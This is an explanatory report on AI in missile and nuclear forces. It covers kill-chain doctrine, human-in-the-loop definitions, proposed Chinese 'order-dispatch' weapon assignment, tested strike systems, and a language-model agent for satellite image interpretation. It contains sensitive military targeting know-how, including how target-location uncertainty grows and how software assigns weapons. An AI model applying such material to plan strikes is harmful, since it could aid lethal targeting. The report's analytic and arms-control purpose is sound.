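# AI in missile and nuclear forces: sensing, targeting, decision support and human judgement

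## The kill chain, strategic forces and degrees of automation

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort images from satellites and drones, pick out possible targets and propose weapons for them. Some of these forces also operate long-range missiles, some of which carry nuclear warheads. The usual shorthand for all of this, "AI in the kill chain", is a poor one because it covers both software that labels a photograph and a weapon that chooses what to hit. Distinguishing between such systems requires a few terms, most of which come from American military doctrine.

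### Six steps and a moving ship

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and judging the result. In 1996 Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The remark became an unofficial slogan, which later grew to include "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the resulting six steps as the US Air Force's procedure for targets that turn up too late for the day's plan.

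Suppose a land-based missile force wants to hit an enemy warship far out at sea. In the find step, a satellite or patrol aircraft detects something on the water that might be worth attacking. Commanders should already have decided where to look and what to look for. In the fix step, staff confirm that the object is the warship and not a tanker, and locate it precisely enough to shoot at, which may require diverting more sensors from other work. They then track the ship by keeping sensors on it continuously. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and may have to find it again.

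In the fourth step, confusingly called "target", staff decide what effect the strike should have, check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and get approval. These requirements can make it the longest step. The engage step begins with confirmation that the ship is hostile and an order to the launcher's crew, who must receive and understand it. It ends when the missile arrives. Sensors then observe the ship again so that staff can assess the damage and say whether to fire again.

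At 30 knots, the ship travels 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) during a missile's 20-minute flight. If no sensor sees it in that time, it can be anywhere inside a circle of that radius, which covers about 314 square nautical miles. The naval forum CIMSEC (2024) calls this circle the area of uncertainty. Its radius is the ship's speed multiplied by the time since the last good observation, so its area grows with the square of that time. That observation may be well before launch. If the staff spent 40 minutes on checks and approval with no fresh track, the position is an hour old when the missile arrives, the radius is 30 nautical miles, and the area is nine times as large.

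Estimates for actual missiles come out at a similar size, though they too are sums on paper and not measurements. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) reckoned that ships fleeing at full speed could be some 13 km from where they started if China fired its DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile, from maximum range. Sandboxx's *Long-distance targeting is much harder than people think* gives a flight of 23 to 24 minutes for a weapon covering 1,500 miles at Mach 5, and a search area of more than 452 square miles. At 2,000 miles the area passes 754. (A circle with a radius of 12 nautical miles, which is 24 minutes' sailing at 30 knots, has an area of 452 square nautical miles, so those are evidently the miles meant.)

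A force can speed up the steps before launch, send the missile a newer position in flight, or give the missile sensors to find the ship itself. Sandboxx doubts that mid-flight updates will reliably reach a hypersonic weapon, because the plasma sheath that forms around it can block radio signals. CIMSEC expects missiles that search for targets to let fleets fire on less information. These missiles would also do part of the fixing and targeting after the last person in the chain has acted. To save minutes, the U.S. Air Force recommends running steps in parallel, but it warns in the same chapter that rushed decisions leave less time for coordination and raise the risk of friendly fire, harm to civilians and wasted duplicate attacks.

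### Chain, web and mesh

Different sensors, command posts and weapons can carry out the six steps. In a July 2026 report on Chinese military research for the American research group CNA, Welch, Broyles and colleagues distinguish three ways of connecting this equipment. A kill chain, in their narrower sense, runs through specific nodes, such as a particular satellite, command post and launcher, so the strike fails if the satellite does. A kill web offers several sequences, so an aircraft or a radar can replace the satellite. A kill mesh contains so many potential paths and such varied systems that it takes algorithms to work out which sequence to use. Welch and colleagues regard meshes as more resilient than chains or webs, but add that a mesh's sequences may be less predictable.

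A mesh involves automation by definition, because software does the routing. The software can assemble a path from sensor to launcher and then wait for an officer to approve the shot. A simple chain of one radar and one gun can fire without anyone's approval. How much a network does without people is separate from how complicated it is, and a military that announces a "kill web" has disclosed something only about the network's complexity.

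### Who has to act

A decision-support system is software that sorts information, ranks targets or proposes actions for a person to decide on. One example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, describes the difference as one between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

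People describe the arrangements between those two in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or stands ready to halt it. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first roughly to what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which can engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The second comes closest to an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The article gives Israel's Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and attack radar emitters, as an early example of a weapon that arguably met the full definition of autonomy.

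The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in American policy on autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the policy's 2023 revision. Horowitz (2025), who was the official in charge of that revision, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders still cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard with no agreed measure. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within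 90 days.

A weapon's place on this scale can depend on orders as much as on engineering. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator still makes the final call once the drone has identified a possible target. The drone could run the whole mission under supervision, but its users reportedly keep a human in the loop. Outsiders have difficulty judging how automated a weapon is in use, because the unit operating it sets rules that are not in the specification sheet and can change them.

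A person's choice of target can also become outdated, as a ship's position can. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The swarm looks semi-autonomous because the operator selected the formation. But if the drones now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it, they are arguably selecting the targets themselves. The Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the swarm still counts as semi-autonomous.

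### Full automation

A kill chain is fully automated if it runs from find to engage without requiring anyone to act between the first detection of a particular target and the attack on it. Assessment is excluded because it happens after the strike. Earlier decisions, such as rules of engagement, target priorities or the order to switch a system on, do not count as human acts here, since every military system depends on them. An optional veto does not count either, so a system that fires unless an officer presses a button is fully automated under this definition.

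This differs from the definition of an autonomous weapon, which concerns only what the weapon does after someone activates it. The missile that searches for its ship may well be an autonomous weapon, but if an analyst confirmed the contact and a crew fired the missile in response, the chain needed human acts and was not fully automated. If operators launch a Harpy before any radar has switched on, and it then detects one and dives on it, the Harpy completes every step from find to engage on its own.

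Most kill chains will mix automated and human steps. For the ship, software might scan satellite images and flag the wake, an analyst might confirm which vessel it is, and software might hand the track from one satellite to the next. A program could then propose a launcher, an officer could check and approve the proposal, and the missile could find the ship in its last minutes of flight. Some steps suit automation better than others. Searching images is high-volume, repetitive work, and Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. A false alarm at that stage means someone has to look again. Approval carries legal duties, and an error there can kill the wrong people.

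Once the other steps in the kill chain run at machine speed, human approval becomes the slow step, and the time pressure falls on the person who gives it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines, and expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence ambiguous. If an officer has ten seconds to decide and sees only the software's summary, the chain does not count as fully automated, because a person still approves. Assessing whether that person is exercising judgement also requires evidence of how long they had, what they could see besides the recommendation, and how often anyone refused approval.

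### Strategic forces and nuclear command

Strategic forces are nuclear forces together with the long-range missile forces that a country organises or commands alongside them. The American ones rest on the nuclear triad, which *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. US Strategic Command is responsible for strategic deterrence and would use these forces if ordered to. In China, the Rocket Force, a branch of the People's Liberation Army, operates both nuclear and conventional land-based missiles. A dual-capable missile can carry either kind of warhead, so a country that detects one in flight may not know which kind it is carrying. Software for aiming conventional missiles at ships can therefore end up close to nuclear weapons even if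 nobody intended to automate a nuclear strike.

Presidents, generals and crews direct nuclear forces through a separate system. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes nuclear command and control from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The first is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the facilities, equipment, procedures and people through which that authority takes effect. American doctrine divides the work into five functions. The comparison with the kill chain in the last column is loose.

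| Function | What it covers | Nearest part of the kill chain |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | None |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | "Target", largely worked out in advance |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Find, fix, track and assess |
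| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation over the use of nuclear weapons | The approval within "target" |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable | Engage, and also calling off |

Cortino and Murphy caution that the functions are distinct on paper but will blur together in a crisis. They also describe the "always/never" requirement, which has no equivalent in the six steps. The system must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and must never allow a launch or detonation without that authority or by accident. An anti-ship force mostly wants speed from software, but speed helps with only the first half of that requirement. Shanahan notes that leaders may have a few minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, which means retaliating after detecting an attack and before it lands, but would have days or weeks in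 other scenarios.

He worries more about AI in the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and decision aids whose output reaches nuclear commanders than about a machine with launch authority, a danger he considers well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. Those commanders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. By his account, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could. He bases this argument on how the systems connect, not on a documented failure. It implies that a survey limited to formally nuclear systems would miss the most likely route by which AI could affect a nuclear decision.

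### Grades of evidence

Public claims about military AI run from journal articles to sworn statements about combat, and commentary often treats them as equal. Five grades keep them apart:

- Proposed: an official, officer, company or scholar has argued for a system or announced a plan to build it.
- Researched: someone has published a design, simulation or laboratory result, or filed a patent.
- Tested: a working version has run in a trial or exercise.
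- Fielded: an armed force has it in service.
- Used in war: a force has employed it against an enemy.

Each grade is the minimum that the public record supports, so the true grade may be higher. Welch and colleagues make this point about their Chinese material, which is mostly about concepts because journals publish those readily, while deployment details are too sensitive to publish. The true grade may also be lower, because companies and governments have reasons to exaggerate. A high grade is not evidence that a system works well.

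The grade also has to apply to a specific function, since a system can be in service for one job and only on trial for another. One example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous and had attacked with no data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that description and presents precision strikes as a task for a human operator. The Kargu-2 therefore belongs in the highest grade as an attack drone, but whether it selected its own targets in Libya remains in dispute.

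## China's missile forces and AI-assisted target assignment

China's Rocket Force keeps the country's land-based nuclear missiles ready to retaliate, and in a regional war it would fire conventional missiles at air bases, ports, command posts and ships. China founded the force in 1966 as the Second Artillery Corps to operate nuclear missiles, and gave it conventional ones in the 1990s. At the end of 2015, China renamed it the Rocket Force and made it a full service alongside the army, navy and air force.

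The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces, issues nuclear orders to the Rocket Force. The Rocket Force controls regional bases, which control the brigades that operate the launchers. The same bases also control the conventional brigades. But since 2016 five theatre commands have run joint operations in their own regions, and in a war over Taiwan the Eastern Theater Command would want to use the conventional brigades' missiles alongside its own aircraft and ships. It is not publicly known how much authority it would have over those brigades. This matters for any software that assigns targets across services, because someone must have the authority to commit all the weapons it can assign.

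China's missile force, then called the Second Artillery, reportedly began a pilot project in command automation in 1973, more than four decades before "intelligentization" became policy. Intelligentization is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. It is the last of the three stages in which Xi summed up the PLA's modernisation in 2020. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain the order of the stages in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons in quantity. Informatisation connects them and turns what they sense into data. This produces more data than people can handle, so AI has to manage it and speed up decisions.

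Much of the thinking comes from abroad. Kania (2025) writes in *Command Confrontation* that the PLA closely studied American and Russian concepts. Welch and colleagues found that Chinese analysts also treat the kill chain itself as an American idea. The analysts' writing implies that China must close its kill chain faster than the United States closes its own.

### Order and dispatch

In January 2025 two officers, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, described an "order-dispatch" model of precision strike in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. The term is familiar in China from ride-hailing and food delivery, where a customer places an order and the platform dispatches it to a suitable driver. Welch and colleagues, who research kill webs, also list commercial order management among the technologies they hope to use.

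Staff usually decide in advance which unit will strike which target. Gao and Chen propose "not predetermining strike platforms", in the translation by Wang and colleagues. Under their proposal, a target list would be sent out and updated in real time. A decision-support system would compare what each available weapon can do and how much damage it would probably cause. It would then assign the strike, link the units that will carry it out, and close the kill chain.

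Suppose an enemy warship appears on the target list, and an aircraft, a submarine and a missile brigade could all attack it. The aircraft is 40 minutes away and the submarine would give away its position by firing, so the software picks the brigade. If the brigade's launchers are reloading, the software assigns the target to the next best weapon without calls between services.

Software is attractive here because there are too many possible assignments to compare by hand. If ten weapons are available against six targets, and each weapon goes to one target, there are 6 to the power of 10 possible assignments, or about 60 million. Most make no sense, but staff would still compare only a handful, and their comparison would be out of date whenever a ship moved or a launcher fired. The software's results can only be as good as its estimates of expected damage, however, and they also depend on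 the value given to each target. That value is a commander's judgement, whether an officer enters it on the day or a programmer wrote it into the software months before.

Gao and Chen do not make clear where a human would act in this model. They call the software a decision-support system, which suggests that a person decides, but they also have it assigning strikes and closing the chain "autonomously". The published passage is consistent with an officer having to approve each entry on the target list between detection and attack. It is also consistent with a fully automated chain, in which sensors add entries by themselves and a launcher fires on receiving its task. The passage is a proposal and does not describe an existing system.

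The closest system to a working version is the Intelligent Precision Strike System made by Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. It took part in a PLA exercise, according to Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025). It sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes, which covers most of what Gao and Chen describe. A video on Norinco's stand at the Zhuhai air show presented almost all of this as autonomous except the command to fire, which was left to a person. The autonomy claim comes from the company selling the system, though, and an exercise shows little about how the system would cope with an enemy trying to deceive it.

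Wang and colleagues doubt that current AI could take over the whole sequence. They think existing systems are suited to spotting and classifying possible targets, but tactical decisions may require "robust world models", which include a working grasp of physics, cause and effect, and ethical and social risk. They concede that many decisions to fire are clear enough for today's software; a warship alone in open water, for example, is an easier case than a launcher parked beside a hospital.

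### What Chinese researchers publish and what the PLA tries to buy

Three American studies from 2026 give the fullest public picture of how far this has gone, and they rest on different kinds of document.

For the RAND study, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries published between January 2024 and July 2025. The journal articles came from 16 journals, a list that grew during the search. Many of these journals do not put full texts online, so some of the review relies on abstracts. They also could not tell which articles mattered, because papers this recent have few citations.

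The PLA publications reviewed include research on every part of the kill chain, such as recognising radar jamming, identifying groups of aircraft, tracking ships in infrared images, planning fire, and estimating whether an approaching drone is scouting, attacking or acting as a decoy. They contain much less evidence of use. They discuss faster decision-making and coordination among many autonomous systems only conceptually, with no concrete applications or published results. State television did report later, in January 2026, that researchers had tested swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. Documented everyday use is mostly in logistics, where army, navy and air force units all report using AI to run warehouses, although studies of AI in weapons far outnumber those of AI in logistics.

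Welch and colleagues, writing for CNA, sorted Chinese research on kill chains and webs into three phases: conceptualising, developing and deploying. Most of the work they collected belongs to the first phase, in which researchers define the components of a kill web, model it mathematically, devise measures of its performance and run simulations. Almost half the articles acknowledged government or military funding, so the interest is not purely academic. The team found some evidence of development, including patents. They also found a brief defence ministry statement relevant to deployment, about optimising kill chains in recent exercises, but no detailed account of a kill web in operation.

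The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power portrays a more advanced opponent whose kill chains and webs threaten US forces, and US Space Force leaders have made the same point. Welch and colleagues infer from these statements that Chinese publications do not show the full extent of China's progress. They also judge that Chinese researchers' ambitions go well beyond what the PLA has demonstrated.

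These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon may be right about the danger even though the public record contains almost nothing on automated target assignment. A missile force could threaten American ships with a few well-rehearsed chains from satellite to launcher, run largely by people on the telephone, without a web or software that chooses the weapon. The Pentagon's view deserves some weight because it has intelligence that journal readers cannot see, but it also has budgets to defend, and its claims cannot replace a published test.

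Procurement records show more directly what the PLA wants in the near term. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests and extract the main details, then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese. The collection contains no classified documents or requests for major weapons. Most of the requests they analysed have small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes.

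Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking. The PLA wanted software to combine satellite, radar and video data, follow ships, pick out submarines by sound and see through camouflage. Some requests aimed to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and a few covered damage assessment after a strike. Others were closer to the order and dispatch stages of an attack. One called for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to support fire and reconnaissance across domains, and another for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft or drones over distances of more than 200 miles.

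A request shows that an office wanted something and perhaps had money for it, but not that a contractor delivered it or that it worked. Probasco and colleagues point out that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object to be detected, so some requests, especially those about space, may have nothing to do with attack. Outsiders will find it hard to check their reading, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual documents, which they treat as sensitive.

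### A staff assistant for battalion commanders

According to the technology news site CW Pakistan, researchers led by Bo Huang at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) published a paper on 12 March 2026 about a military command system that uses language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and write plans. The system reportedly combines these models with live battlefield data, filters out noise, ranks information by importance and points commanders to tactical gaps. The paper reportedly describes it as part of a command platform that can support battalion-level operations, and suggests that it may be the first autonomous command tool in frontline use anywhere.

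The functions in that account, sorting information and pointing out gaps, are staff work and do not match the label. The commander still decides what to do about the gaps. "Frontline" is also unlikely to mean combat, since China was not at war. Until there is independent evidence, this report classes the system as researched, although its developers claim it has gone further.

The journal's history is another reason for care, because press summaries of its papers can spread widely. The paper appeared in *Command Control and Simulation*, which belongs to a research institute of China's state shipbuilding corporation. In January 2024, a newspaper report on an earlier paper in the same journal tied Baidu's commercial language model to a military laboratory. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day, reducing its market value by about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP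 report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed that the paper established any such link with the PLA.

Other Chinese researchers have given AI far more authority in a simulation. The South China Morning Post reported that a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang holds supreme command in large computer war games. Its designers gave it the experience, habits of thought and flaws of a human commander, and they confine it to the laboratory.

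### How much of this concerns the Rocket Force

Very little of this evidence comes from the missile force. Gao and Chen serve in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command. The other PLA Daily authors whom Wang and colleagues name come from ground units, a provincial command, military universities and the Academy of Military Sciences. Their sample of 16 journals includes those of the air force and navy engineering universities, but not the Rocket Force's. They cite one article from the *Journal of Rocket Force Engineering University*, but it is about planning routes for drone swarms.

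| System or idea | Who is behind it | What the software does | Grade the public record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-dispatch model | Two air defence officers | Chooses the weapon and assigns the strike | Proposed |
| Intelligent Precision Strike System | Norinco, in a PLA exercise | Tracks targets and plans strikes; a person orders fire | Tested |
| Language-model staff assistant | NUDT | Sorts information and points out gaps | Researched; developers claim more |
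| Virtual commander | National Defence University | Commands forces in war games | Researched |
| Warehouse management | Army, navy and air force units | Manages stores | Fielded |

None of the rows is a Rocket Force system, but the force may still have one. It is more secretive than an army logistics depot, and it has a strong motive to adopt this kind of software because its anti-ship missiles depend on fresh information from sensors that other organisations run. Some of the research in the RAND sample, on missile trajectories and on guidance in the last part of flight, would obviously interest it. But motive is not evidence of use. Public evidence does not show that software assigns targets to Rocket Force launchers, and there is even less reason to think it does so for nuclear ones. Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use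 nuclear weapons.

### What worries Chinese officers

PLA authors are franker about problems than the slogans suggest, and the basic problem is a lack of data. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its researchers lack real combat records to train software on. Wang and colleagues found complaints about shortages of air combat and underwater data in particular. Proposed remedies include collecting more data in exercises, adopting common measurement standards, generating synthetic data and using algorithms that can learn from small samples. Synthetic data is of limited use here because it reflects what its makers expect an enemy to do.

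A second worry is whether officers can use AI well. A 2025 PLA Daily article quoted by Wang and colleagues compares AI to a violin, whose sound depends on the player however fine the instrument. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users have to ask it sensible questions, know its limits and settle who is accountable. The PLA has long used the term "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

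AI would also introduce errors of its own. An enemy might feed the software fake signals, maps or videos, and language models can make up information. Several writers fear "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system selects and misses intelligence or options that do not fit its patterns. Others worry about mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. Two co-authors expect AI to change the fog of war but not remove it. In an order-dispatch system, an error in identifying a target would quickly affect the choice of weapon, because the same software that misidentified a ship could also choose the missile to sink it.

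Wang and colleagues found relatively little about escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction in the PLA publications they reviewed, although some Chinese experts outside the military do discuss these subjects. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested, may not appreciate the risks, may write about them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. The evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

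Some Chinese military writing does discuss these risks. A 2020 opinion article in PLA Daily, published before the period RAND studied, raised concerns familiar in Western arms control. It described a fully automated battlefield on which AI picks out targets "from missile silos to aircraft carriers" as soon as war breaks out and designs rapid strikes on them. The article warned that this would give the opponent less time to respond and put both sides under more pressure to strike first, and that a misjudgement in automated strategic decisions could be devastating. It also called the rush to adopt AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which no great power dares fall behind. Within RAND's sample, a 2024 article by NUDT researchers warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action, but it attributed the danger to an unnamed "hegemonic country", which in PLA usage means the United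 States.

So at least some officers have known the argument for years. The RAND review shows that this argument gets little space in current PLA publications, while calls for speed have grown stronger. During the 2026 war with Iran, PLA Daily called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate the technology faster, Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

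### Party control and corruption

One view holds that China's political system will push it towards automated command, because the party demands obedience and software follows orders without taking bribes, forming factions or lying about readiness to win promotion. Leaders who distrust their officers might well prefer a system that sends tasks straight from the centre to the launcher. Xi has had reason for distrust. In 2023 he replaced the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar with men from other services. War on the Rocks reports that on 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. A more ordinary motive, according to Probasco and colleagues, is that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses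 in its officer corps.

The opposite view is that a party leadership that insists on absolute control of the army has little reason to hand decisions to software it cannot discipline. According to War on the Rocks, whenever PLA Daily discusses AI and command, it repeats the assurance that final authority and responsibility stay with the human commander. Corruption also makes the data given to the software less reliable. If a brigade reports missiles as ready when they are not, an order-dispatch system will assign strikes to launchers that cannot fire, and its damage estimates will be wrong. An experienced staff officer might know which units inflate their figures, but the software would accept those figures unless someone had designed it to discount them.

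The evidence partly supports both views. Distrust of officers does seem to encourage decision support. The procurement requests show demand for it, and the "five incapables" give a reason. There is no comparable sign that the leadership wants to delegate the decision to fire. Norinco did not let its software give that command, and the virtual commander remains confined to its laboratory. Wang and colleagues looked for PLA work on making AI "politically reliable" and found none, which is surprising because the party regulates the output of civilian chatbots. They suggest that the PLA may assume AI will be politically reliable. The PLA would presumably have written more on the subject if it were preparing to give machines real authority.

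Formal human approval may add little when commanders rely heavily on decision-support software, because the officers who most need the software's help are the least able to notice when it is wrong. A commander who has trouble judging a situation independently will find it hard to reject a recommendation, especially if he would have to justify the refusal to a party superior.

### Launches that can be misread

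Target assignment carries a risk in this force that it would not carry in an artillery regiment, because nuclear and conventional missiles can be hard to tell apart. The DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 km, can carry either type of warhead, and its crews can reportedly swap one for the other. The older DF-21 has separate nuclear and conventional versions that look similar from a distance.

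When such a missile takes off, infrared satellites detect the heat of its motor. Radars may then track it and narrow down where it will land. Neither kind of sensor can identify the warhead it carries. Its destination is also uncertain early in the flight, and remains so for longer if the missile can manoeuvre late. The country under the flight path has less than half an hour to interpret the launch from context: how many missiles are in the air, what they seem to be aimed at, what China has announced, and whether nuclear units have been behaving unusually.

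Context will often reduce the risk that a conventional DF-26 launch provokes a nuclear response. China has said since 1964 that it would not use nuclear weapons first. A few missiles heading for an air base during a conventional war look like conventional missiles. The DF-26 cannot reach the continental United States, so Washington would have little reason to launch its own nuclear forces before the warheads landed. Russia has fired large numbers of dual-capable Iskander missiles at Ukraine since 2022 without anyone mistaking them for a nuclear attack, though this is weaker evidence because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to lose. The United States bases bombers on Guam, within the DF-26's range, and India has a nuclear arsenal. If China fired a large salvo at either during a crisis in which communications were already failing, it would be harder for the country under attack to wait for the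 warheads to land before responding.

Even before anyone fires, DF-26 launchers leaving their garrisons for a conventional strike may look like a nuclear force going on alert. If American aircraft then destroy them, Beijing may in turn see an attack on its ability to retaliate, even if the pilots did not intend one. Losing nuclear launchers in a conventional war would pressure Chinese leaders to disperse or use the rest.

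This problem would arise every time an order-dispatch system compared weapons. Gao and Chen name two factors for the software to weigh: what a weapon can do and the damage it should cause. By these criteria, a DF-26 will often be the best choice against a distant ship because it is fast and carries a large warhead. Neither factor covers how Washington or New Delhi would interpret the launch. Planners could exclude dual-capable launchers from the software's choices or require a senior officer to approve each use of one. The passage that Wang and colleagues translate contains no such rule.

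## China's satellite agent system and automated remote sensing

Software that assigns weapons to targets needs target data, and for ships far out at sea much of that data will come from satellites. In April 2026 a Chinese research institute unveiled a system in which a language model runs much of the work of interpreting satellite images. As the researchers describe it, the system speeds up one part of remote sensing, which is observation from a distance, here mainly by satellites that carry cameras or radar. Some press reports presented it as automated targeting, which is broader than what the researchers describe.

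### From a request to a command post

The process starts with tasking, in which staff ask for images of a place and planners decide which satellite will take them and when. Satellites follow fixed orbits and many users compete for them, so this is a scheduling problem, which software handles well. *基于强化混合遗传算法的卫星与无人机联合任务规划方法* (Yin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a genetic algorithm that plans observations for satellites and drones together. It generates many schedules, recombines the better ones and repeats, looking for the schedule with the most valuable observations, while a learning program adjusts how freely it mixes and alters them. The method plans for fixed points, and a ship that moves between the request and the satellite's pass is harder to plan for.

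The next stage is collection. Cameras need daylight and clear skies, while radar works at night and through cloud but produces images that look nothing like photographs. AI can do little to speed up this stage, because a satellite's orbit determines when it passes overhead.

The satellite then sends its data to the ground, a stage called downlink. This can be slow because the files are large and the satellite may have to wait for a ground station or relay satellite to come into view. Onboard software can shorten the delay by discarding images of empty sea. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *面向商业航天的空天时空智能体系架构*, propose screening data in orbit instead of sending everything down. In August 2026, China launched two civil satellites that, according to their maker, do some of this computing in space and can deliver disaster warnings in minutes, while conventional satellites typically take hours.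 Sajid (2026), in *China puts 2 AI-powered satellites into orbit*, reports that one will monitor cotton in Uzbekistan and the other will monitor crops in Indonesia.

On the ground, detection software locates objects in an image, and classification software identifies what kind of object each one is. A detector might draw a box around a bright shape on the water, and a classifier might label the shape a tanker or a destroyer. Staff or software then compare the result with other sources, such as drone video or signals from a ship's radio transponder, a step known as fusion. Finally, the result goes to a command post in a form that an officer or another program can use.

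In kill-chain terms, these steps cover finding a target and much of fixing it. Tracking requires repeating them often enough to avoid losing the ship between images.

### A language model in charge of the tools

The system unveiled in April, called the Air Target Agent System in English, covers the middle of this sequence. It comes from the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the study appeared in the *Journal of Space Engineering University*. Kong (2026) described the system in *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance*, published in the South China Morning Post on 29 May and reprinted in Malaysia's The Star. The researchers call the design an "AI brain plus tool army". The brain is a language model that interprets a request, plans the work and allocates computing power. The army consists of AI agents, which are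 programs that use software tools to carry out a series of steps.

Others had built such systems before. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) surveys agents that connect language models to object detectors, mapping software and programs that spot changes between two images. *RS-Agent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these agents, which has a central controller that picks tools and looks up specialist knowledge. Two of the agent's developers work at the same institute, which also produced the model described in *RINGMO-AGENT* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That model is designed to reason about images from different sensors and platforms.

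A patent application from the institute, *Large model-intelligent agent cooperative dynamic extensible remote sensing target interpretation system* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), describes the mechanism in more detail than press reports do. It probably covers the Air Target Agent System, although it never uses that name. The design matches, and one of the inventors shares the name Wang Lei with the study's lead researcher, though the name is common in China.

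In older systems, according to Qi and colleagues, a specialist arranges the steps in a fixed order and has to change the code to add a new algorithm. In their system, a user types a request and the language model splits it into subtasks. For a port, The Star lists ship detection, vessel classification, dock analysis and traffic prediction. The model also works out which subtasks need results from others, and a planning module maps these dependencies as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back. Each subtask runs after those whose results it needs, and subtasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

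Suppose ship detection takes 60 seconds, classification 50, dock analysis 80 and traffic prediction 40. Run one after another, these tasks take 230 seconds. Dock analysis does not need the ship results, so it can run during detection and classification, which together take 110 seconds. Traffic prediction needs both the dock and ship results, so it starts after 110 seconds and finishes at 150. No schedule can be faster, because detection, classification and traffic prediction must run in order.

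The planning module also chooses an algorithm for each subtask. It uses one list of algorithms that suit the type of task and another of algorithms that suit the type of image, scores the candidates with a formula, and picks the one with the best score. To find ships in a radar image of a harbour, for example, it should choose a ship detector made for radar.

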